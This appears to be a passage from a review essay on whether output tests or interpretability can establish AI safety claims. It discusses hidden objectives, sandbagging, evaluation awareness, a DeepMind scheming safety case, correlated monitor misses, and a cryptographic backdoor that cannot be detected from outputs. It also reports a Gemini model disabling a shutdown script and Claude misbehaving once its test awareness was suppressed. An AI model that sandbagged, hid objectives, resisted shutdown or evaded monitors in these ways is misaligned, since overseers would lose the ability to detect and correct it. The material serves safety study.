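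Test questions can also leak into the training data, and models can reach top scores on a test long before they have the wider ability it was meant to measure. These are faults in particular tests, and fresh or harder questions can often correct them. Barez and colleagues also point out that engineers may need to locate a capability in order to remove it without damaging others. That is a good reason to study how a network works, but it concerns repair, and a network can be reliable even if nobody knows how to edit it.

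They add that a test result can become outdated if a model changes after release, but so can a description of its internal workings.

Barez and colleagues call output tests essential because they are fast, cheap and easy to run on a large scale. They think engineers most need to examine mechanisms when they want to identify intentions that don't show in the outputs, understand how a behaviour arises, verify that a capability is absent, or give guarantees beyond the inputs they tested.

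Output tests are much better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. A model that correctly multiplies a series of six-digit numbers can multiply, but one that fails may either lack the ability or have been asked in the wrong way. Internal evidence has a similar weakness. If researchers find and disable the circuit a model normally uses for multiplication, the model might still multiply by repeated addition, using parts they never examined. Proving from the inside that a model lacks an ability requires a nearly complete account of the network, which nobody has for a large model.

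### Dividing the question by type of claim

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, make the need for internal evidence depend on what someone is trying to establish. Both work at Lexsi Labs. They divide claims as follows:

| Claim | Output tests | Internal evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds on bias or robustness | Sufficient | Not needed |
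| A capability is present | Sufficient | Not needed |
| There is no hidden objective | Insufficient | Needed |
| There is no deception | Insufficient | Needed |

The claims in the first two rows are plausible if they are narrow enough. Testers can measure whether a system makes more errors about women than men in a specified population, or whether it withstands a specified kind of disturbance.

Seth and Sankarapu argue that a model that hides a property during testing, such as an objective or a tendency to deceive, leaves the same record as a model that never had it. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective. If a model with such an objective would always behave well in tests, a clean record leaves the chance at 10%. If it would behave well only one time in five, a clean record lowers the chance to about 2%. How much a clean record shows therefore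 depends on how well such a model can hide its objective.

The table has no row for the absence of a capability. Elsewhere, Seth and Sankarapu treat output tests as often able to establish narrow limits on capability, but not limits on catastrophic capability. The distinction makes sense if a dangerous model would have a motive to conceal its abilities, or if a mistake would be serious enough to require much stronger evidence.

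One objection is that regulators already approve aircraft and medical devices on only probabilistic evidence. Seth and Sankarapu answer that physics and chemistry limit the ways in which those products can fail, and that engineers have studied those failures more thoroughly. Like the contrast with aspirin, this explains why a good record is weaker evidence for a network, but it doesn't show that internal evidence is currently strong enough to compensate. Seth and Sankarapu agree that it is not, and call the study of mechanisms "necessary but not yet sufficient" for the most serious claims.

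They propose a trial in which developers would supply three kinds of internal evidence:

- a probe that detects when a prompt calls for the behaviour in question, with an AUC of at least 0.95;
- an experiment identifying the parts of the network whose removal weakens the behaviour;
- a comparison showing that the relevant internal structure appeared during safety training.

An independent verifier would reproduce each result on secure hardware. However, the trial covers only claims that a verifier can check on held-out cases, such as the claim that a model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons. Output tests can already measure refusals. The trial could usefully show whether internal evidence is reproducible, but success would not establish that a model has no hidden objective.

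Seth and Sankarapu think the strongest objection to their proposal is that it might replace one kind of unreliable assurance with another that only looks more scientific. If the trial failed, they would want governments to ask developers for more modest claims. They also say they would substantially revise their position if output tests began to routinely catch hidden objectives before release.

The law does not demand claims of this kind as clearly as Seth and Sankarapu's title suggests. They read Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, as accepting output tests and documentation as evidence. On their reading, California's SB-53 requires developers of frontier models to submit a report describing how they assessed catastrophic risks, and to report critical incidents within 15 days. Under these descriptions, neither law requires anyone to prove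 that a model has no hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu infer that requirement from SB-53 because they think the report would mean little unless the developer could rule out hidden objectives. They acknowledge that legislators may have deliberately asked for documented procedures, knowing that absolute verification is unattainable. Kästner and Crook draw a similar inference from Article 14 of the AI Act, which says human overseers of high-risk systems should "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations", but careful testing could supply much of that understanding.

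### DeepMind's safety case

If the value of a clean record depends on how well a model can hide, a developer could try to show that its model lacks the skill to hide anything important. Google DeepMind took this approach in 2025 with a safety case for its language model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

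DeepMind was concerned with scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. It argued that a model could cause severe harm this way only if it had both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation, including how it had been deployed. It used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities. The case covered use inside the company, and DeepMind expected it to hold for immediate successors within four months.

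For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues spent about four person-months examining this argument. They praised DeepMind for publishing its tests and for being unusually explicit about its reasoning. But they gave six reasons for doubting that the test results could support the conclusion, and held that any one of them, if strong enough, would be sufficient.

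Some of Barrett and colleagues' objections concern the particular tests DeepMind used. They count only about three distinct tests among the eleven for situational awareness, because nine essentially measured whether the model noticed that it had to change a configuration file to finish a task. They also found that two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim and two gave weak evidence against it. DeepMind could answer these objections with more varied tests.

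It would be harder to answer the objection about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can. A model that fails a test of situational awareness on purpose must already have some situational awareness. To take its failure at face value is therefore to assume part of what the test was meant to show. (A model with a little awareness might still be too inept to sandbag consistently, so the assumption may be correct, but DeepMind needed an argument for it.)

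The clearest example of the underdetermination argument is an objection to the awareness tests. A model that leaves the configuration file alone may not have realised that the file was stopping it from finishing the task, or it may have realised this and chosen not to act. The outcome is the same, so the test cannot distinguish a model that lacks awareness from one that has it but does not use it. Barrett and colleagues note that DeepMind neither looked for awareness in the model's internal states nor used techniques designed to draw out hidden abilities. Those techniques also test outputs, so even here internal evidence is not the only possible remedy.

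Barrett and colleagues also argue that systems capable of severe harm typically need a failure probability of around one in a billion, and that black-box testing alone cannot demonstrate this. Whether they are right depends on what can be inferred statistically from a clean test record.

Their broadest objection is that DeepMind never explained why behavioural tests were enough to support such a serious conclusion. In traditional safety engineering, people use several kinds of evidence to support a claim that dangerous failures are absent, including formal analysis, experience of the system in operation, the reasons behind its design and independent assessment. DeepMind relied almost entirely on testing. The objection does not rule out a good explanation, or show that the missing evidence must come from inside the network, since a long and well-monitored period of limited use would also help.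 But a developer that wants to rely on tests alone for a system that could do severe harm should have to explain why they are enough.

Barrett and colleagues judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show stealth or situational awareness on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in use. They were unsure whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had meant it as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for a deployment decision.

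DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and was able to comment on a draft. In the safety case, it had already listed sandbagging, evaluation awareness, overly specific tests and noisy human baselines as possible weaknesses, but said the case would still hold in the near future. That judgement may have been reasonable for four months. Barrett and colleagues object that DeepMind neither estimated the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable.

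## The case that neither kind of evidence is enough alone

A model that can hide something from its testers might also hide it from people who inspect its activations, and even when a model hides nothing, the inspectors' tools sometimes give wrong results. Two arguments from May 2025 start from problems like these. One is that every method of checking a network is prone to serious errors, so engineers need several. The other is that networks are too complex to explain part by part, so researchers should study them at a higher level.

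### An isolated demand for rigour

Neel Nanda leads a team at Google DeepMind that works on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by working out what its parts do. He used to accept a common argument for this work, which is that a capable and deceptive AI system could tell its testers whatever they wanted to hear, but faking the internal processes behind its answers would be much harder. On this view, only internal evidence could show whether the system was deceptive.

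In May 2025 Nanda wrote that he had changed his mind about the argument. He called it an "isolated demand for rigor", because its proponents hold output tests to a strict standard that they don't apply to internal evidence. Superposition can spread a feature over many neurons, and the tools for finding such features make errors and miss things. Researchers also have no independent record of what a network is doing, so they can't easily tell whether an explanation is right. Networks also seem to contain many rare special cases and half-learned patterns alongside their tidier structure. Nanda guesses that a capacity for deception would be in the tidy part, but he isn't sure.

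Nanda thinks it is especially hard to prove that something is absent, since an inspector who finds no circuit for deception may simply have missed it. It is unclear whether the inspector would need to understand 90% of the model, 99% or 99.99% to rule one out. One reply is that someone who understood 99.9% of a network could run only that part. Nanda answers that the part they thought they understood might still carry information they hadn't noticed, for example in the exact values of its activations.

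This is a reason to be less confident in both kinds of evidence, and it doesn't make output tests any better. Nanda doubts that even the two together would make a superintelligent system safe to a high standard, by which he means perhaps a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He admits that this is a forecast about future research and could be wrong. His argument matters less for an X-ray classifier, which has no motive to deceive anyone and doesn't need to meet that standard.

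Nanda wants engineers to use a portfolio of imperfect checks. Some would be improved output tests, such as reading a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) or putting the same question to many copies that cannot coordinate. Probes could monitor a model with little computation while people use it. Internal evidence could also show whether a model passed a test only because it recognised that it was being tested, or suggest explanations for odd behaviour that researchers could then check in other ways. Such evidence can be useful without being more accurate than output testing, as long as it catches some faults that output tests miss.

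### Two checks that each miss one fault in ten

Suppose a model gives 1,000 faulty answers. An output check misses 100 of them, and a probe also misses 100. The number that get past both depends on how many of the output check's 100 misses the probe catches:

P(both miss) = P(output check misses) × P(probe misses, given that the output check missed).

If the errors are independent, the probe misses 10% of those 100 answers, so 10 faults get through, or 1% of the total. If both checks miss the same 100 answers, all 100 get through, or 10% of the total, and the probe adds nothing. In general, the share that gets through is 1% + 9% × ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two checks' misses. Even a modest correlation of 0.3 gives 3.7%, almost four times the figure for independent errors.

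Output tests and probes of a model's activations are likely to miss some of the same faults. Engineers usually train a probe on examples of faults they already know about, so a kind of deception that nobody has thought of will be missing from both the tests and the probe's training data. Likewise, if no test input contains a hidden trigger, the activations recorded during those tests won't show what the trigger does. Training can add to the problem, because if developers keep adjusting a model until the probe stops firing, the faults that remain may be the ones the probe can't detect.

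Researchers therefore have to measure how often both checks miss the same fault. They can collect known faults, perhaps ones they planted, and count how many get past both checks. A hundred faults would be too few to reliably distinguish a true rate of 1% from one of 3.7%, because we would expect one double miss in the first case and about four in the second. Several hundred would be better, but planted faults may still be easier to catch than natural ones.

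It also matters how engineers combine the checks. The 1% figure applies only if both checks examine every answer and a warning from either is enough to flag it. For monitoring, Nanda suggests using a probe as a cheap first layer and running a more expensive check when it fires. This saves money, but a fault now has to set off both checks to be caught. If the errors are independent, 81% of faults will do so and 19% will get through, which is worse than using either check alone on every answer. The benefit is fewer false alarms. If each check wrongly flags 5% of good answers, only 0.25% will set off both, compared with 9.75% that set off at least one. The probe should therefore be set to fire readily, even if many of its warnings are false.

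### Networks as complex systems

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, think mechanistic work starts from a mistaken assumption. Meteorologists do not forecast the weather by following every molecule, and few psychologists explain behavior by adding up the contributions of neurons. Such systems have huge numbers of components with many weak connections between them, and scientists usually understand them by studying larger patterns. Hendrycks and Hiscott believe the same approach suits neural networks.

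They also argue that a short explanation of an advanced model has to leave things out. The model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might be a paragraph long. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they say, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model. A short explanation will tend to omit rare cases where no simple rule gives the right answer, and those are often the cases where a system is dangerous.

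This is a good argument against explaining a whole network briefly, but inspectors often have a narrower question. The error in the leap-year program is one missing rule, which takes one sentence to describe however large the program is. CLIP's tendency to classify an apple by its paper label is also easy to describe. Size is a bigger obstacle when an inspector wants to say that a network has no such fault, because the rare cases the inspector left out might contain one.

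To support their argument, Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent" and list methods that raised hopes and then disappointed. These include sparse autoencoders and saliency maps, which are supposed to highlight the parts of an input that mattered most. In another case, DeepMind researchers spent months finding a group of neurons involved in one task in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. When they changed the format of the task slightly, those neurons accounted for the model's performance less well.

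The comparison with weather does not count against every kind of mechanism. Forecasters ignore single molecules, but their computer models still describe how the weather works at a manageable level of detail, using physical laws about how air moves and exchanges heat. Kästner and Crook allow for this kind of description when they say that the parts of a mechanism need not be single neurons.

### Representation engineering

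Hendrycks and Hiscott's alternative is representation engineering, which focuses on patterns of activity across many neurons. Researchers find a pattern that corresponds to something they care about, such as honesty, and then measure, strengthen or suppress the pattern.

A simple way to find a pattern is to average activations over many examples, as Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains for the concept of a cat. For honesty, researchers could average activations over honest statements and subtract the average over dishonest ones. Suppose a layer has three neurons, and the averages are (11, 4, 2) for honest statements and (5, 4, 10) for dishonest ones. The difference is (6, 0, −8). Dividing by its length, 10, gives the direction (0.6, 0, −0.8).

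Projecting the two averages onto this direction gives 5 for honest statements and −5 for dishonest ones. If a new statement produces activations of (6, 7, 7), its reading is 0.6 × 6 − 0.8 × 7 = −2, which is on the dishonest side. Researchers can also steer the model by changing its activations while it runs. Adding five times the direction gives (9, 7, 3), which raises the reading to 3. If the model then becomes more honest, that is some evidence that the direction affects its behaviour and isn't merely correlated with it.

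The averages can mislead if the dishonest examples also happened to be longer or more formal. The direction might then track length or formality, so a probe can learn a shortcut just as the network itself can. A single reading is also a far shorter summary of a layer than any circuit diagram, so Hendrycks and Hiscott's worry about losing rare cases applies to their own proposal, at least when someone uses it to argue that a model is reliable. Researchers have to test the reading on examples to find out how well it works, and those examples may not include the rare cases either.

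Representation engineering uses activations, so the evidence it provides is still internal. Hendrycks and Hiscott reject the search for a detailed mechanism, but they don't think engineers should look only at outputs.

### "Pragmatic" interpretability

Nanda became more pessimistic about full explanations during 2025. Wiblin, who interviewed him that year, summarised him as believing that the field's most ambitious vision "is probably dead". In the interview, published by 80,000 Hours, Nanda called himself "a big convert to probes", which he described as a simple, boring technique that works.

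That December, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that DeepMind's team had stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering. The team now chooses a problem that matters for safety, finds a measurable "proxy task" to stand in for it, and tries the simplest methods first, including methods that use only outputs. It had already cut back its work on sparse autoencoders, which had proved less useful than hoped.

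While solving maths problems in one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. This looked like self-preservation. Its chain of thought suggested that it was confused by instructions to finish the problems and also allow the shutdown. When the team added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. They did not need internal evidence to explain the behaviour.

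Their main example of useful internal evidence comes from Anthropic. Its tests found no misaligned behaviour in the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with evaluation awareness from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Internal evidence therefore exposed a fault that the output tests had missed, as Nanda's portfolio requires. But the intervention may have changed more than the model's awareness of being tested, so the rate in ordinary use may not be 8%.

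Nanda and colleagues also warn that a proxy task can be too easy. A lie detector that only catches a model thinking "I should lie now" would do very well on a benchmark made of such cases but fail on strategic deception. Someone reading the model's chain of thought might well miss the same lies, in which case the two checks would have correlated errors.

Hendrycks apparently commented under the announcement that the outcome was "entirely foreseeable". His view does not seem to have changed, and Nanda's has moved towards it. They still differ in that Nanda and colleagues think sparse autoencoders are useful for discovering things nobody was looking for, and do not want all ambitious work to stop.

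### Replies from defenders of mechanistic work

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), OpenAI researcher Leo Gao defends the original goal of mechanistic understanding. He compares output testing to debugging a program with print statements, which reveal a little at a time, and mechanistic understanding to using a proper debugger. He also thinks people who know why a safety method works are more likely to foresee when it will stop working. This second argument is stronger, because future models may be very different from those engineers can test now.

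Gao says there has been real progress. In 2022, researchers explained a simple behaviour of a language model with a circuit of over two dozen attention heads (components that move information between words), each with 64 channels. He and his colleagues can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But they did this in new models they had trained to be easier to interpret. Gao guesses that the method could extend to existing models. He acknowledges that every current technique scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding, and that full understanding may be impossible.

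A commenter on Gao's essay objects that even a narrow question about a network can require knowledge of the whole network, because hidden structure elsewhere might make the answer wrong. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* replies to this kind of pessimism that impossibility results for arbitrary programs need not apply to the programs people care about. Engineers have, for example, proved mathematically that some complicated software meets its specification. That is a fair reply to a claim of impossibility, but the example may not carry over to networks, because their weights come from training rather than from programmers.

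*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* disputes the claim that the field has produced almost nothing. It cites a 2013 method that helped researchers build a leading image classifier, and later discoveries about language and vision models that led to better designs. These examples show that studying a network's internals can help engineers improve it, but not that anyone can use internal evidence to certify a network as reliable.

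Hendrycks and Hiscott also say it is only an assumption that networks reason in ways people could grasp. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract and understand. They call this a hypothesis, and it may hold for only some behaviours.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) makes the most optimistic recent claim. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, earlier helped persuade the field that many neurons mix unrelated concepts, but he now thinks researchers misread the evidence. For instance, a neuron in InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars seems to detect a V-shaped contour that they share. From a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a large language model, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron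 poles" have one main function. (A pole is one side of a neuron's range, so each neuron can have two.) If he is right, superposition is less of an obstacle than many researchers believed.

Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI…* He thinks Cammarata's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz adds that the 90% cannot be compared directly with the under 2% found in the earlier study of GPT-2's neurons, because the two studies measured different things.

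Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis. Even if the estimate holds up, knowing the main function of most neurons would not by itself show how they combine to produce an answer. His audit also left 2% to 4% of the poles unexplained, and a rare fault could depend on some of those.

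## How much can a clean test record prove?

An output test can miss a rare fault as easily as someone inspecting neurons can, but with an output test we can calculate how rare the fault has to be to go undetected.

### No failures in n tests

Suppose a system fails on each input with probability p, and a failure on one input makes a failure on the next neither more nor less likely. The chance that it gets through n tests without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that a clean record leaves plausible, we ask which value would make such a record a one-in-twenty event:

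(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

After n tests without a failure, statisticians are 95% confident that the failure probability is below 3/n, a result they call the rule of three. This means that a system with a higher failure probability would pass all n tests less than 5% of the time. It is different from a 95% chance that the failure probability is below 3/n, which would also depend on how plausible such a low value was before the tests.

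| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion |

The calculation does not depend on what is inside the system, so a pocket calculator and a network with a trillion weights need the same number of tests. This is the best argument for treating a network as a black box when the reliability target is modest. Thirty thousand tests is manageable for many image classifiers.

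A system that fails once in 100,000 inputs is ten times better than a target of one in 10,000, but it still has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 tests. With one failure in n tests, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, so a developer who planned in advance to allow one failure could meet the same target with about 47,000 tests. A developer who just keeps testing until the results look good can no longer claim 95% confidence.

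### One failure in a billion hours

The same arithmetic applies to hours of operation. To show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, someone would have to run it for about three billion hours without a failure, which is over 340,000 years. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the test would still take 34 years.

Engineers do set targets like this. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a flight-control system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait for the first failure to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli add that these systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

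*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why the target is so strict. At a rate of one failure in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure over 30 years, and each aircraft probably carries several systems that could fail in this way.

Developers normally fix bugs as they find them, so another way to estimate reliability is to project the improvement forward instead of waiting for a clean run. Butler and Finelli did this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first bug was removed to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years. Progress slows because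 the bugs that cause the most failures tend to show up first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

Another approach is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and use the majority output. If each of three versions fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But when Knight and Leveson gave a million inputs to 27 versions of one program, the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence predicts. An output check and a probe can also miss the same failures. Modest testing can't establish that failures are independent. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours, a thousand times more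 often than if they failed independently. A hundred years of testing would most likely show no joint failure.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding safety level, but states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

These results come from systems that act many times a second, and some neural networks are easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system takes one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could reach the aviation target in 1.3 years. Testers can run a year's worth of medical scans through a network in far less than a year. A language model that answered 100 million requests a day would answer three billion in a month. But somebody still has to decide whether each answer was right,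 and Butler and Finelli point out that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

Barrett and colleagues, who reviewed DeepMind's safety case, were therefore right that black-box testing cannot show a failure rate of one in a billion for a system that runs in real time or needs expert judges. Their claim would be weaker for a short task done on a huge scale, if software can recognise every failure.

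### What people believed before the test

Littlewood and Strigini prefer to ask how confident an observer should be about the next stretch of operation. They show that someone who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate, and then sees t₀ hours without a failure, should put the probability of t more clean hours at

t₀/(t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 hours without one is 50%, and the chance of another 9,000 is 10%. A 50% chance of another billion hours without a failure requires a billion failure-free hours of testing first.

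Prior knowledge can support a stronger conclusion than this, but when the target is far beyond the length of the test, the conclusion rests almost entirely on that prior knowledge. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer wants to conclude that a system has even odds of running for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only 1,000. The observer essentially has to believe this already for the test to leave them believing it.

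Such a belief might come from the record of the people and methods behind the system, which computational reliabilists also count as evidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculate how strong this evidence is. If a method has succeeded on all of n earlier projects, and we knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, that chance is 92%, which leaves an 8% chance that the new system misses its target. This assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and nobody knows how to measure that resemblance. Adding a long clean test increases confidence that the system meets its target, but not dramatically.

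They argue that it is difficult to know before release that software is highly reliable, not that such software is impossible. They mention the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. People knew how reliable the switches were because so many had been in use for so long.

### Miles on the road

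*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) used the zero-failure calculation to work out how far self-driving cars would have to drive without a single death to show that they were probably no worse than human drivers. Deaths on American roads occurred about 1.09 times per 100 million miles, and dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing that the cars were 20% better than human drivers would take billions of miles.

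Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a fleet's injury rate can be estimated after fewer miles. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, compared Waymo's taxis, operating with nobody in the driver's seat, with human drivers in the same places, on the same types of road and in the same types of vehicle. The taxis had significantly fewer crashes involving any reported injury, an airbag deployment or a suspected serious injury. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where the taxis had 96% fewer crashes with a reported injury (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer with an airbag deployment (76% to 98%). The taxis were not significantly worse in any of the eleven types of crash.

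This is about as good as evidence from outputs gets. The inputs came from real streets, the sample was large enough to give narrow confidence intervals, and crashes are easier to recognise than bad medical advice. The result also didn't depend on interpreting the network's activations.

This evidence has limits. Waymo employees carried out much of the research, and the company supplied the mileage. Human drivers do not report every minor crash, so the comparison depends partly on how researchers correct for the missing ones. The result applies to the cities and roads where the taxis drove up to January 2025, and Waymo kept changing its software during that time.

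The distance is also only about a fifth of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. At the national rate, we would expect 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles, so a fleet of ordinary human drivers would have a 54% chance of driving that far without a death. The study is therefore strong evidence about injuries but weak evidence about deaths. A car that avoids injuries will plausibly usually avoid deaths too, but this is an inference from how crashes happen, and it would fail if the car had a rare fault that caused only very severe crashes.

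### What the rule of three takes for granted

The test inputs must represent the inputs the network receives in use. Suppose an X-ray network gets 30,000 scans right, but only 30 of them show children. For scans like the collection as a whole, the bound is one error in 10,000. For children, solving (1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05 gives a bound of about one error in ten. A children's hospital that bought the network because of its clean record would be relying on those 30 scans. Littlewood and Strigini add that nobody could convert a result from one environment into a prediction for another.

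The trials must also be independent. If 30,000 video frames come from 100 drives, and the network tends to handle either all the frames in a drive or none, the sample is closer to 100 trials than to 30,000. The bound on the failure rate is then about 3% instead of 0.01%. Testing a language model on 100 questions, each reworded 300 times, creates the same problem.

Testers also have to score the answers correctly. If they notice only half of all failures, a clean record supports an upper bound of 6/n on the failure rate, twice the usual 3/n. But this correction works only when they know what fraction of failures they miss. If they always accept a certain kind of fluent, wrong answer, no number of tests will reveal it.

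Finally, the system must stay the same, and developers often change their neural networks. Littlewood and Strigini note that a repair to ordinary software may introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it could be than the old one. They think the only way to regain confidence is to run the repaired program for a long time without seeing a failure caused by the repair.

*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) explains why updates are a particular concern in machine learning. Adding training data can lower a model's overall accuracy or its accuracy for the group it serves worst. Presenting the same data in a different order can produce a substantially different model. If two hospitals each retrain their copy of a network on local patients, they will eventually have two different networks with the same name, which may give different diagnoses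 for the same symptoms. The test record from one hospital is then only limited evidence that the other hospital's network is reliable.

An updated model can be more accurate on average and still get cases wrong that the old model got right. Hatherley describes the compatibility score, which is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right. Suppose the old model is right on 9,700 of 10,000 cases, the new one is right on 9,800, and the compatibility score is 99%. The new model has corrected 197 errors and introduced 97. Doctors who had learned when to trust the old model will not expect the new errors, and Hatherley cites research in which teams of people and models performed worse for a while after an update.

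Leaving a model unchanged does not keep its test record valid either. Hatherley gives the example of a celebrity's illness that prompts many more people to seek a diagnosis, so the patients no longer resemble those in the training data. Developers have to choose between an old model with new kinds of inputs and a new model with a short record. They can rerun the old tests after every update, but if they use the scores to choose between candidate updates, the tests gradually stop being a fair sample and developers eventually need new cases.

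### When the trigger is rare in testing

A hidden trigger makes the difference between testing and use as damaging as it can be. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, asks how accurately someone could estimate a model's risk in use from outputs alone if the model might contain one. The risk is the model's average loss, where the loss on each input is a number from 0 (no harm) to 1. His first result is for an evaluator who draws test inputs at random and cannot choose them. For any way of turning the results into an estimate, there is a possible model for which the average error is at least

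(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

The symbols have these meanings:

- m is the number of test inputs;
- ε is the probability that a test input sets off the trigger;
- δ is the probability that an input in use sets it off;
- L is the difference between the average loss on inputs that set off the trigger and the average loss on those that do not.

The formula comes from comparing a safe model with an unsafe one that behaves identically except on trigger inputs. Their risks in use differ by at least δL. The chance that all m tests miss the trigger is (1 − ε)ᵐ, in which case both models produce the same test record. The evaluator must then give both the same risk estimate, which is wrong for at least one of them.

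Take a trigger that turns up in one test input in a million but in one in ten in use, and that always causes the maximum loss. Then ε = 10⁻⁶, δ = 0.1 and L = 1. With 10,000 tests the bound is

(0.1 × 1/4) × (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.025 × 0.99 ≈ 0.025.

The smallest worst-case error an evaluator can achieve is about twice the lower bound given by Srivastava's proof. The safe model's risk is 0 and the unsafe model's is 0.1. Because their test records are identical, the evaluator can do no better than estimate 0.05, which is off by 0.05 in either case.

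By the rule of three, 10,000 clean tests would put the failure rate below three in 10,000. That bound is correct for the test inputs but may not hold under different conditions, and the unsafe model fails on a tenth of the inputs it receives in use. The same problem can arise without anyone planting a trigger. One of Srivastava's examples is a car whose developers tested it on data with very little snow, and whose owner lives where it snows all the time.

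To have a 95% chance of meeting this trigger, an evaluator would need about three million test inputs but only 29 inputs from actual use. A limited release in which people watch the system closely and can undo its mistakes could therefore reveal more than a very large test before release.

### Choosing the test inputs

Evaluators can follow up anything odd instead of drawing inputs at random, and Srivastava's second theorem covers the case where they choose every input in light of earlier answers. He imagines a trigger set scattered over all possible inputs by a random mathematical rule. Each new input then has the same chance ε of belonging to the set, however the evaluator chooses it, and m inputs have at most an mε chance of including a trigger. The resulting bound on the error is (εL/4)(1 − mε).

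With the same numbers as before, this is only about 0.00000025. A trigger scattered evenly over the inputs is as rare in use as in testing, so it cannot do much harm on average. Srivastava acknowledges that the theorem therefore does not show that a skilled tester could miss a large risk. Many realistic triggers, such as the year in a prompt, are also much easier to guess than randomly scattered ones.

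To make a trigger that is both impossible to guess and common in use, he uses a trapdoor one-way function from cryptography, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. In his construction, each input has two parts, and the model misbehaves only if applying the function to the second part gives the first. Random inputs almost never satisfy this condition. If each part is 128 bits long, the chance is one in 2¹²⁸. But someone who holds the key can take any first part and compute a matching second part, so every input that person supplies can set off the trigger. An evaluator with realistic computing power has almost no chance of telling this model from a safe one by its outputs.

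This result depends on standard cryptographic assumptions that nobody has proved. It also requires that the evaluator cannot compute the function even in the easy direction. An evaluator who could would pick any second part, calculate the first, and trigger the misbehaviour immediately. The construction describes sabotage by someone who also controls the inputs the network receives in use, and Srivastava says his bounds do not imply that typical trained models contain anything like it.

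### Does looking inside avoid the limit?

Srivastava contrasts these results with a theorem about an evaluator who has a probe for the trigger. Let γ be the probe's quality, which is its rate of correct alarms plus its rate of correct all-clears, minus 1. A probe that is right 90% of the time in both cases has a γ of 0.8. He shows that

m ≥ (18/(γ²r²)) × ln(12/η)

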